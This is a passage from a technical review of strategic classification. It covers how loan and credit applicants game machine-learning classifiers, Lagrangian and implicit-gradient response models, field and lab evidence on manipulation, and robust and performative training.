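so everyone moves by the same vector, wherever they start. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0, its score is simply x, and ε = 1. A move of 2 units then costs 2, so applicants are willing to move just as far as in the original example, but the shortcut moves everyone up by exactly 1.

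| Original score | Best response | Score-climbing response |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −2 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The applicant at −1.5 could get a loan but stops short, the one at −0.2 overshoots, and the other two move for no benefit. The shortcut finds only half of the applicants who could cross. Tripling the bank's score would change no decisions but make everyone in the model move 3 units at a cost of 4.5, more than twice what a loan is worth. With the bank's original cost, which equals the distance moved, the shortcut may have no solution. If each unit of movement raises the score by more than 1, moving further always adds more to the score than to the cost, so the modelled applicant never stops.

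To best respond to a neural network, people must also know where its decision boundary is, which may be unrealistic. Xie and Zhang, in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, instead assume that people have only local information about the classifier. Someone who knows only which small changes would raise their score might behave more like a score climber than a best responder.

### Finding the cheapest way across

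Geary and colleagues instead write a rejected person's best response as a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise over z: c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) < 2,

where γ is a small positive number that puts the person just inside the accepted region.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns each constraint into an adjustable penalty. With the standard signs, the combined objective is

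L = c(x, z) − μ₁(f(z) − γ) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2), with μ₁ and μ₂ at least 0.

The 2026 paper has a plus sign in front of μ₁, where Geary and colleagues' 2025 workshop version has a minus sign. The plus sign would reward people for staying rejected.

The algorithm changes z to lower L and changes the multipliers to raise it, resetting any negative multiplier to zero. While the person is on the rejected side, μ₁ grows and pulls them harder towards the boundary. If they overshoot, μ₁ shrinks and the cost pulls them back.

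For an applicant at −1 facing a threshold of 0, with γ small enough to ignore, L is lowest where z + 1 = μ₁. The applicant reaches the threshold when the multiplier μ₁ is 1. An applicant at −1.5 needs a multiplier of 1.5, and one at −0.2 needs 0.2. The shortcut is the same calculation with μ₁ fixed at 1 for everyone, so it is correct only for people who start exactly 1 unit below the threshold.

Some people cannot cross the decision boundary at a cost below 2, and for others the search may end at a poor solution. Geary and colleagues therefore check every result. If the classifier would still reject the person, or the move costs 2 or more, they reset the person's features to their original values.

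On simulated data with a linear classifier, the Lagrangian response reproduced the exact best responses, while the shortcut overshot for some people and missed others. For neural networks, the Lagrangian response is only a local solution. It is guaranteed to be the best one if the cost is convex and the score is concave, not convex as Geary and colleagues say. A concave score makes the accepted region convex, so it has a single nearest point. A convex score makes the rejected region convex instead, and a person inside a long, thin rejected region may settle on an exit at one side when the other side is closer.

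### Differentiating the constrained response

The sigmoid method differentiates a single kind of condition, that the slope is zero at the best response. The constrained problem has conditions for the multipliers as well:

- The slope of L with respect to z is zero.
- μ₁(f(z) − γ) = 0.
- μ₂(c(x, z) − 2) = 0.

The last two say that a multiplier can be positive only when its constraint holds with equality. Let u stand for z, μ₁ and μ₂ together, and write all the conditions as F(u, θ) = 0, where θ is the network's parameters. If θ changes slightly, u has to change in a way that keeps F at zero, so

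(∂F/∂u)(du/dθ) + ∂F/∂θ = 0, and therefore du/dθ = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

By the implicit function theorem, the derivative du/dθ exists if ∂F/∂u is invertible. Its z component is ∂Δ/∂θ, the part of the response gradient that is hard to compute for neural networks.

Inverting the matrix for every person would be slow, so Geary and colleagues approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a series. The series is the matrix version of 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for numbers a between 0 and 2. They also strictly limit the number of steps in the response search during training.

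For the applicant at −1 and a threshold of t, the conditions are z + 1 − μ₁ = 0 and μ₁(z − t) = 0, again ignoring γ. If t rises by 0.1, both z and μ₁ must rise by 0.1, so the method correctly gives the presented score a derivative of 1.

But this derivative is of little use for training. As before, the loss of an applicant who stops at the threshold does not depend on t, so the direct gradient and the response gradient cancel. The same happens with any network, because the condition on μ₁ holds the score of everyone who moves at γ. The exact total gradient therefore comes only from people who do not move. Implicit differentiation captures where the others go, but not that some of them would no longer move if the boundary shifted.

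The bank example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the bank's score is x − t and it trains on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y(x − t))), which is similar to the hinge loss but smooth. Geary and colleagues train their networks with the same loss, which they call cross-entropy. The table shows where the threshold ends up when it starts at 0.

| What the bank's training follows | Final threshold | Error after people respond |
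|---|---|---|
| Loss on original scores | 0 | 20% |
| Direct gradient on presented scores | 0.44 | 16% |
| Direct gradient plus exact response gradient | −0.57 | 26% |
| Loss measured from the shifted boundary, as in the strategic hinge | 2 | 0% |

The bank does worse using the exact total gradient than it would by ignoring responses. Creditworthy applicants who don't need to move pull the threshold down, because a lower threshold gives them a better score. The bad risks who stay are all at least 2 units below the threshold, where their loss is already small, so they hardly push it up. The bad risks who move should push it up, but they contribute nothing to the gradient.

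The actual method may behave differently, because its approximations keep the two parts from cancelling exactly and a network can reshape its boundary in ways that a single threshold cannot. But an exact gradient would not explain any advantage the method has in practice.

### Testing a response without knowing the true one

Nobody can calculate the true best responses to a neural network, so approximations can't be checked against them. Geary and colleagues found a way to rank approximations anyway. They say a response method games a person if it changes the decision that person receives. The agreement between two methods is the number of people both methods game, divided by the number at least one games.

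Suppose everyone whom an approximation games is someone who could truly gain by moving. Then the true best response games all of these people too, and the agreement simplifies to

(people the approximation games) / (people who are truly gameable).

The denominator is unknown but the same for every approximation, so the approximation under which more people game the classifier agrees better with the truth. The supposition holds because a move that passes the check on acceptance and cost is one the person could really make. However, the test measures only who crosses the decision boundary, so a method that moves people farther than necessary isn't penalized as long as the cost stays below 2.

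The next table gives the percentage of people each method gamed on nine datasets. The classifiers are linear models and small neural networks, trained without accounting for how people would respond.

| Dataset | Linear, score climbing | Linear, Lagrangian | Network, score climbing | Network, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 3.1 | 24.5 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| Credit card default | 1.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
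| Employee | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.8 | 24.9 | 5.0 | 20.9 |
| Houses | 1.5 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| HR Analytics | 3.8 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Mobile | 35.0 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 28.8 |
| Statlog | 1.5 | 32.0 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Water quality | 0.0 | 16.8 | 0.7 | 12.8 |

In 17 of the 18 comparisons, more people game the classifier under the Lagrangian response, often several times as many. The exception is the employee network, where the error bars overlap.

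The Lagrangian response is better than score climbing but may still be inaccurate. Geary and colleagues set the cost for each dataset so that about half of the people could game a linear classifier trained on the original data. If the same is true of the linear classifiers in the table, the Lagrangian response found about three quarters of the people who could game them in the mobile data, but fewer than 1% in the employee data. Comparing it with the exact formula for linear classifiers on these datasets would show how accurate it is.

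### Training networks against the approximate response

The 2025 experiments used only the direct gradient, with data from Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrowers' records. An ordinary network was 73.6% accurate when nobody moved, but 50.0% accurate against the Lagrangian response. Training on score-climbing responses left accuracy against the Lagrangian response at 50.1%. Training on Lagrangian responses raised it to 54.3%, but accuracy when nobody moved fell to 62.5%. The network trained on Lagrangian responses was gamed by 70% of people, compared with 61% for the ordinary network. A more accurate classifier can be gamed more often because the people who move include those who deserve acceptance.

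The 2026 paper adds the total gradient. In an artificial example, a disc of positive cases lies next to a half-ring of negative ones. The network trained with the direct gradient still accepted most of the negative cases. Training with the total gradient moved the boundary farther from them, and the network accepted fewer.

For the main comparison, Geary and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units in four ways. The table gives their strategic accuracy as a percentage.

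| Dataset | Ordinary training | Direct gradient, score climbing | Direct gradient, Lagrangian | Total gradient, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | **85.5** |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | **82.5** |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | **76.9** |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | **64.2** |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | **96.0** |
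| HR Analytics | 78.8 | **80.3** | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | **86.0** | 64.5 |
| Statlog | **71.0** | 68.0 | 69.5 | **71.0** |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | **62.3** |

The total gradient is the best method on six datasets, ties with ordinary training on one and loses on two, so the results are more mixed than Geary and colleagues' conclusion that it is consistently better. It comes last on HR Analytics, and on the mobile data it is about 21 points behind the direct gradient with the same response model. The loss on the mobile data is enough to put the direct gradient ahead on average, at 76.5% to 75.7%.

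Three of the six wins, on credit card default, employee and water quality, are within the printed error bars. The paper labels these bars 95% intervals, but they are probably too narrow. The accuracies on Statlog are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test cases, and with that many cases the printed bar of 3.2 points would be a single standard error. If the bars were twice as wide, they would overlap the nearest rival's for every win except customer churn. The bars also leave out the variation between training runs.

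The choice of response model has a clearer effect. Training on score-climbing responses gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on six of the nine datasets, including a 13-point drop on customer churn. Switching from score-climbing to Lagrangian responses improved accuracy on eight datasets when both used the direct gradient.

The test favours the Lagrangian methods. Geary and colleagues did not have the true best responses, so they simulated the test population by combining the two approximations. A person crosses the decision boundary if either method finds a way to do so. Since the Lagrangian method usually finds a way for far more people, networks trained on it faced a test population much like the one in their training. Geary and colleagues also treated every feature as equally easy to change, which is rarely true of real features.

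## How closely real people follow the modelled response

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from simulated people who behave much as the learner's response model predicts. Real applicants may behave differently, and if they do, the response gradient improves the classifier for behaviour they don't show.

### Expecting too much movement or too little

If people don't respond as modelled, a classifier may guard against moves they never make or fail to guard against moves that are larger than expected. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call these errors over-defence and under-defence in *Beyond Rational Illusion*.

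The bank can suffer from both. Its threshold of 2 is right only if applicants have a reach of 2, meaning they will move that far for a loan but no farther. If their reach is *a*, the bank accepts everyone with an original score above 2 − *a*, and its error is |2 − *a*|/10.

| Real reach | Error at a threshold of 2 | Who gets the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Creditworthy applicants between 0 and 2 |
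| 1 | 10% | Creditworthy applicants between 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0% | Nobody |
| 3 | 10% | Bad risks between −1 and 0 |

The first two rows are over-defence and the last is under-defence.

Lv and colleagues prove a lower bound on the harm from over-defence. Let P be the share of the population who stay put although the response model predicts they will move, τ the fraction of these people who get a different decision at their actual position than at their predicted one, and ε the classifier's error rate on them at their predicted positions. The classifier's actual error then exceeds its predicted error by at least P(τ − 2ε). If half of the bank's applicants never move, then P is 10%, τ is 1 and ε is 0, so the bound is 10 percentage points, which equals the actual increase.

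Their account of under-defence is less convincing. Their example is people who overshoot the predicted endpoint under a linear classifier, but a linear classifier that accepts people at its boundary also accepts everyone beyond it, so overshooting changes no decision. The harm in the last row of the table comes from people the bank expected to give up but who moved anyway.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

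The best evidence on how far real people will go to manipulate a classifier comes from a field experiment in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*) gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which turn phone data into a credit score. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding, and some borrowers were already gaming the scores. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), retells a news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions and then took $30,000 in a day.

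Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to rules instead. Each week, the app showed every participant one of three offers:

- In control weeks, the payment did not depend on how they used their phone.
- A simple rule paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.
- A complex rule paid for a prediction, for example up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a high income.

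The control weeks and simple rules supplied the data for a response model, and the complex rules tested the classifiers trained with it.

In this response model, a rule pays β for each unit of a feature, and changing the feature by d costs ½cd². The participant maximises βd − ½cd², so the best change is

d = β/c.

With many features, β becomes a list of payments and c a matrix. Every extra call earns a little more, so nobody has to reach a threshold. The experiment therefore tests how strongly people respond to a gradual reward. It doesn't test whether they jump to a cutoff, and aggregate data on credit scores and restaurant ratings show little sign that they do.

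The researchers estimated c by comparing each person's behaviour under a randomly chosen payment with their behaviour in control weeks. A reward of one US cent per text increased texts by about 24.5 a week. The same reward for each person called during working hours increased that number by only 0.5, so that behaviour is much harder to change. Paying for missed incoming calls had no clear effect. In general, people found it easier to change outgoing communications than incoming ones, and texts than calls. Complicated statistics, such as variation in call length, were harder to change than simple averages.

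People also differed in their ability to game the classifier. Someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill accounted for little of this difference, since participants with advanced skills found manipulation only about 10% easier.

These differences matter more than the average response. If all the bank's applicants have a reach of 2, it can raise its threshold by 2 and make no errors. If half have a reach of 1 and half a reach of 3, every threshold between 1 and 3 gives an error of 10%, because the bank can't tell an applicant who is good at gaming the rule from a creditworthy one. The strategy-robust rule therefore relies less on features that some people can change much more easily than others.

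Björkegren and colleagues compared this rule with LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak features and treats behaviour as fixed. When participants had money at stake, the strategy-robust rules were more accurate on average. Telling participants the details of the rule reduced the performance of the LASSO rules by 23% and of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3%.

The direction of this result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. Based on the standard errors, the loss from transparency is between about 11% and 35% for the standard rules, and between 1% and 18% for the robust ones. Robust training is estimated to remove 59% of the loss, with a range of 22% to 96%.

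Other features of the design affect how far the result carries over to lending. The researchers held focus groups to find the best ways of manipulating each behaviour and discussed these with participants when they enrolled, so people may have gamed the rules more skilfully than ordinary borrowers would. But participants had only a week to respond to each rule, whereas borrowers have time to discover new tricks. The response model also benefited from using costs measured on the same kind of people using the same app. Even without manipulation, phone use predicted some of the target characteristics poorly. In the 2020 version, it explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores.

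### Misjudging what the classifier rewards

The Kenyan app included an earnings calculator. People without one have to work out for themselves how to spend their effort, and they often do it badly.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative who was applying to college. An AI system would judge the application on either two or four features, such as the resume and the cover letter, and a bar chart correctly showed the weight of each. Participants had ten hours to divide between the features. The first four hours on a feature raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each.

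| Features and weights | Best plan | All ten hours on one feature | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found a best plan, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. With unequal weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important feature, but participants spent on average 2.1 hours less than that with two features and 4.1 hours less with four. In the four-feature version, 18 of the 24 participants also spent time on the least important feature, where any time was wasted.

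Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this as misperception, in which people act as if large weights were smaller than they are and small weights larger. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even when the weights were similar, the participants who made mistakes put too much time into the resume, which had the lower starting score. Some people may dislike leaving any feature untouched.

People who misjudge a classifier's weights can change their features too little or too much. Suppose a college weights two features at 0.75 and 0.25 and accepts totals of at least 50, but applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. An applicant with features (40, 60) has a real total of 45 but believes it is 48. If effort is measured by straight-line distance, they move to about (42.3, 61.5), expecting to pass, but their real total is 47.1 and the college rejects them. An applicant at (52, 30) has a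 real total of 46.5 but believes it is 43.2. They move more than twice as far as necessary and end up with a real total of 53.7.

The two applicants share a mistaken belief but are strong in different features. In the noisy response model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, by contrast, people's errors are independent. If qualified people tend to be strong in the feature whose weight everyone overestimates, as the first applicant is, most of those who stop short will be qualified. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can therefore do worse with biased applicants than with perfectly rational ones, even if it knows about the bias and adjusts its classifier.

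The study is limited evidence about real applicants because the task was hypothetical and took about five and a half minutes, and participants earned an hourly rate. People with months to prepare and a college place at stake might plan better.

A poor plan may also lower a person's score only slightly, so a response model can be wrong about what people do and still be nearly right about their scores. In the version with two unequal features, if the weights were 0.75 and 0.25, the best division would be eight hours on the more important feature and two on the other. Moving 2.1 hours from the first to the second would lower the total score by only about 1.4 points out of 100.

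### Asking a language model what to do

In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared a standard model of how people respond to a classifier with advice from three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They took 1,000 profiles from real data in each of five settings and asked each language model how the person should divide their effort. The prompts described the situation but not the classifier. The study had no human participants, and its simulated people followed the advice exactly.

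The table shows the average increase in the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Standard response model | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

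Xie and colleagues conclude that the standard model is a reasonable approximation of how advised people respond as a population. The law school and public assistance figures support this, and the hiring figures support it less strongly. The figures for loan approval, the standard example in this field, do not support it, because the advice achieved at most about a tenth of the predicted gain.

The individual choices differed much more. The classifier is logistic, so the standard response model gives everyone in a setting the same plan. In hiring, that plan puts almost all the effort into computer skills. GPT-5 put 0.68 into computer skills and 0.38 into education on average, and GPT-4o put slightly more into education than into computer skills. Each language model's advice also varied from person to person.

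The loan setting suggests why the averages can also differ. The plan that best exploits that classifier is mainly to take out more real estate loans, and it even lets monthly income fall. GPT-5 advised people to reduce their debts, use less of their available credit and earn more. That is sensible advice for dealing with a lender, but this classifier barely rewarded it. A bank that trained against the standard response would be defending itself against a strategy that its applicants' advisers had not suggested.

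The comparison does not show how people would respond to a published rule, because it changes both how the response is produced and whether the classifier is available. The standard model computes responses using the classifier, while the language models produced advice without access to it. If an applicant pasted a published rule into the prompt, the advice might be much closer to a best response.

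### A response model with psychological biases

Another approach is to build people's known biases into the response model. Lv and colleagues do this with prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and exaggerate small probabilities. In the response model, someone with features x chooses x′ to maximise

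w(p)(1 − r)^α − κ w(1 − p) r^β − κλ c(x, x′)^β,

where p is the chance of acceptance after the move, and r is the person's rough idea of how close to acceptance they are now. The value of r runs from 0 to 1 in coarse steps, such as 0.2, because people judge their own position only approximately.

The first term is the attraction of being accepted. It is largest for people who do not expect acceptance, because they would gain more from it. The exponent α (0.8 by default) makes the value of a gain grow less than proportionally with its size.

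The second term is the fear of rejection, which is strongest for people who expect to be accepted. Its exponent β is 0.7, and the factor κ makes losses count more than gains. Lv and colleagues set κ to 2.25.

The function w distorts the probabilities in both terms:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At the default γ of 0.7, a 10% chance feels like 17% and a 90% chance feels like 78%.

The last term is the cost of moving, scaled by λ. It is also multiplied by κ, because Lv and colleagues assume that people experience effort as a loss.

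If α, β, γ and κ are all 1, the expression reduces to p − r − λc. Since r does not depend on the move, this is the standard model, with acceptance worth 1.

For example, suppose that λ = 1, r = 0.2, and someone could raise their chance of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.8. In the standard model, they would accept any cost up to 0.6. With the default biases, the benefit feels slightly larger, at 0.66, but they would accept a cost of only up to 0.17, because that cost also feels like 0.66. Lv and colleagues allow for a variant in which effort does not feel like a loss, which removes κ from the last term and raises the limit to 0.55. Whether this person gives up too easily therefore depends mostly on whether effort feels like a loss, which a survey or experiment could measure.

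Lv and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the standard response model and with their own, then tested the classifiers on simulated populations. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | Biased people, standard training | Biased people, prospect training | Rational people, standard training | Rational people, prospect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 72.4 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
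| Credit card default | 69.5 | 82.4 | 76.1 | 77.0 |
| Diabetes | 64.7 | 74.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| German credit | 68.2 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Spam | 78.4 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| Simulated payment fraud | 73.2 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 80.4 |

Prospect training gains 9 to 13 points when people are biased, and loses at most about 3 when they are rational. But the biased people followed the same formula as the response model, with similar parameter values. In one run, their κ ranged from 1.8 to 2.25 and their γ from 0.65 to 0.75, while training assumed 2.25 and 0.7. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates small errors in these values, but it doesn't show that the formula describes how anyone behaves.

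The only evidence from human behaviour is in an appendix. It uses data on a hiring task and a medical task, which Lv and colleagues credit to a 2025 version of the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Prospect training raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.8% on the hiring data and from 71.9% to 78.3% on the medical data. The average distance between predicted and actual moves fell by half in the hiring task and by about a third in the medical task. The results are encouraging, but the appendix doesn't report the number of participants or any margin of error. It also compares the formula only with exact best responses, so a simpler model with random errors might do just as well.

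A lender that fitted such a model would also learn which applicants give up too easily. Whether it would be ethical to use that knowledge is a separate question.

### Training for a range of possible costs

An institution that knows people's costs only roughly can minimise the highest loss over a set C of plausible costs, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do for linear classifiers. Levanon and Rosenfeld had proposed an earlier version:

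minimise over f: max over c in C of Σᵢ ℓ( f(Δ_c(xᵢ; f)), yᵢ ),

where Δ_c is the best response under cost c. If the bank knows only that its applicants' reach is between 0.5 and 2, the solution is the midpoint, a threshold of 1.25. Its error is then at most 7.5%. If it guessed 0.5 and the truth was 2, its error would be 15%.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the idea on artificial data with two features and two well-separated classes. The cost of moving a distance d was vd², so people would move at most √(2/v). The true v was 0.5, which gives a maximum distance of 2, but the learner's estimate of v was 2, which gives a maximum of only 1. Worst-case training covered every v from 0.3 to 3.7, which gives maximum distances from about 2.6 down to 0.7.

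| What the learner assumed | Accuracy after people responded |
|---|---|
| The wrong cost | 74% |
| A range that included the true cost | 91% |
| The true cost | About 100% |

Worst-case training recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost by using the wrong cost. Its success depended on the width of the range, which let v differ from the estimate by up to 1.7. The true value differed by 1.5. A slightly narrower range would have excluded the true value, and the method would have guaranteed nothing about how people really behaved. With a very wide range, the classifier gives up accuracy to guard against costs that nobody has.

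Unlike Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's one-shot method, this version does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the best worst-case classifier. The one-shot method is meant for institutions that must commit to one classifier, such as a government agency that cannot try several bad policies while it learns how people react. Its training procedure is guaranteed to come within a certain distance of the optimum. That distance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve it.

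The worst case in Levanon and Rosenfeld's objective is a single cost function that applies to everyone, but the Kenyan participants had different cost functions. An institution facing such a population needs to know how much costs vary from person to person as well as their likely average, and a range of possible averages does not show that variation.

### When a wrong model is still worth using

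Suppose a response model is wrong, but its predicted error rate for every classifier is within η of the real one. The real error rate of the classifier that looks best under the model can then be at most 2η higher than that of the best classifier, because the model's prediction may be up to η too low for the chosen classifier and up to η too high for the best one.

One can take η to be the total variation distance between the data the model predicts and the data people produce. This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one event. If applicants' reach is 1 but the bank assumes 2, then at ordinary thresholds a tenth of all applicants move in the model but not in reality. The distance is 0.1, so the bank can lose at most 20 percentage points of accuracy through its choice, and it actually loses 10.

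Lv and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, but they keep the real data fixed when comparing classifiers. Because people respond differently to each classifier, a guarantee about the optimal classifier requires the modelled response to be close to the real one for every classifier the learner might choose.

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) uses a condition of this kind. In its procedure, the institution collects data under several classifiers, fits a response model to those data, and picks the classifier that the fitted model predicts will do best. Part of the excess loss comes from the model being wrong and remains however much data the institution collects. The rest comes from the limited sample and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

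Methods that use only observed losses avoid the lasting error that a wrong model of people's responses causes, but they need far more data, especially when the classifier has many parameters. When data are scarce, a method with a wrong model therefore does better if its lasting error is smaller than the model-free method's error at that sample size. With enough deployments, the model-free method overtakes it.

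People's actual responses can differ greatly from the modelled response. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's example of the hidden curve, a classifier trained with a wrong response model did far worse than one trained without any response model.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which the learner assumed that changing each of three features cost twice as much as it really did and ignored how changing one feature affected the cost of changing another.

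| Training method | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3,961 |
| Strategy-robust, wrong costs | 10.8 |
| Strategy-robust with wrong costs, then retrained once | 4.4 |
| Strategy-robust, true costs | 1.9 |

When the costs it assumed were wrong by a factor of two, the robust rule still had a much lower error than ordinary regression, but it did no better than giving everyone the same score, which the simulation's settings imply would have an error of about 10. One round of retraining on people's actual responses recovered much of the lost accuracy, and a second reduced the error to 2.5. Ordinary regression also recovered with retraining, but its first retrained rule still had an error of 626.

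## When training shapes behaviour rather than predicting it

An institution with a good response model can use it to predict how applicants will behave under a classifier it has already chosen. It can also use the model to choose a classifier that will lead applicants to behave in the way it wants. These two uses are easy to confuse with each other and with the fact that people react to classifiers.

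Suppose the bank trains in the ordinary way and sets its threshold at 0. A fifth of applicants raise their scores to reach it, so the classifier changes behaviour even though training didn't account for this. If the bank then uses a response model to estimate its losses from bad loans and sets money aside to cover them, it has predicted the change but kept its threshold at 0. Only a bank that picks a threshold of 2 because of how applicants will respond is shaping behaviour in the sense that matters for the rest of the argument, because it chooses its classifier for its effect on behaviour.

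Training shapes behaviour, rather than just predicting it, if it would have chosen a different threshold had people's responses not affected the loss. The amount of movement does not distinguish the two cases, because a fifth of applicants move at either threshold.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a deployed classifier into two parts. Let φ be the classifier in use now and θ its replacement, and let L(a, b) again be the loss of classifier a on the data that people produce in response to classifier b. Then

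L(θ, θ) = L(θ, φ) + [ L(θ, θ) − L(θ, φ) ].

The first term is the new classifier's loss on the current population, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss when people respond to the new classifier, and reducing it is steering. The equation is true by definition, because L(θ, φ) cancels, but it separates two ways of reaching a low loss.

If the bank's current threshold is 0, applicants with original scores between −2 and 0 have already moved up to 0. The table breaks down the error for several new thresholds, with changes in percentage points.

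| New threshold | Error on the existing population | Change when people respond | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1% | +18 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | −20 | 0% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 leaves the error on the existing population at 20%, because the bank would stop accepting the bad risks clustered at 0 but start rejecting just as many creditworthy applicants between 0 and 2. The whole gain comes from changing how applicants behave, since those creditworthy applicants move up to 2 and the bad risks give up. By contrast, nearly all of the apparent improvement from a threshold of 0.1 disappears when people respond.

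The third column can be zero even when people move. At a threshold of 1, the errors on the existing population are creditworthy applicants whom the bank rejects, while the errors after people respond are bad risks whom it accepts. The column is zero there because the two groups happen to be the same size.

The split depends on which population serves as the reference. The next table divides the same two changes of threshold using four different ones.

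| Reference population | From 0 to 1: learning | From 0 to 1: steering | From 0 to 2: learning | From 0 to 2: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has responded | +10 | −20 | +20 | −40 |
| People have responded to 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| People have responded to 1 | 0 | −10 | +10 | −30 |
| People have responded to 2 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −20 |

For the move from 0 to 1, learning accounts for the entire gain under one of the four references and none of it under the other three. For the move from 0 to 2, steering accounts for at least the entire gain under all four. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the population under the current classifier as the reference, which is sensible because an institution that ignored responses would train on those data. But attributing a percentage of an improvement to steering means little without specifying the reference.

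A bank that sets its threshold at 2 can fairly be described as trying to defend itself against gaming. If nobody could change their score, a threshold of 0 would make no errors, so the bank is only avoiding the errors that gaming would have caused. But the defence works by getting creditworthy people to change their scores, and whether that helps or harms them is a separate question.

The split also measures a threshold's effect regardless of why the threshold was chosen. If a regulator ordered the bank to use a threshold of 2, the numbers in the first table would be the same, even though training had not chosen that threshold for its effect on applicants.

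### Ways for responses to reach the parameters

Training can shape people's behaviour only if the effect of their responses on the loss influences the classifier's parameters. The response gradient is one way this can happen. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists randomised experiments and A/B tests as other ways. For example, a company that tries two classifiers on different groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the better results has selected for people's responses without modelling them.

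An institution may not need to experiment if it can simulate the response accurately. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it could then repeat the cycle of training and response as often as it likes before deploying anything, and they suggest that simple retraining inside the simulation would work well. For the bank, though, simulated retraining from a threshold of 0 would stop near 1, just as real retraining does. A simulation therefore leads to the optimum only if the institution also uses it to compare how classifiers perform after people respond.

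Training that uses none of these routes tends towards stability. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* without assuming anything about how people respond. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single classifier on the same data. If a learner deploys T classifiers in turn, an equal mixture of them is stable to within its regret divided by T. For many standard methods, including gradient descent on convex losses, that ratio shrinks towards zero as T grows.

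The mixture matters because a single stable classifier may not exist. In an example that Farina and Perdomo take from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the published forecast is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster retrains on the latest outcome, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, with a squared error of 1 every time. If the forecaster instead publishes the average of all past outcomes, the forecasts settle around one half, with a squared error of about one quarter, which is the lowest possible.

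A stable outcome is often worse than that. A bank that stays at a threshold of 1 has no regret but an error of 10%.

Shaping behaviour also requires a roughly correct model of how people respond. A bank that sets its threshold at 2 to influence applicants will fail if none of them can change their score.

### Who adapts to whom

People must also have time to respond to one classifier before the next replaces it. Otherwise they in effect lead and the classifier follows, as with the spammers who anticipate a frequently retrained filter. Zrnic and colleagues call an institution reactive if it updates its classifier faster than people adapt. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a reactive institution ends up at the solution in which people lead.

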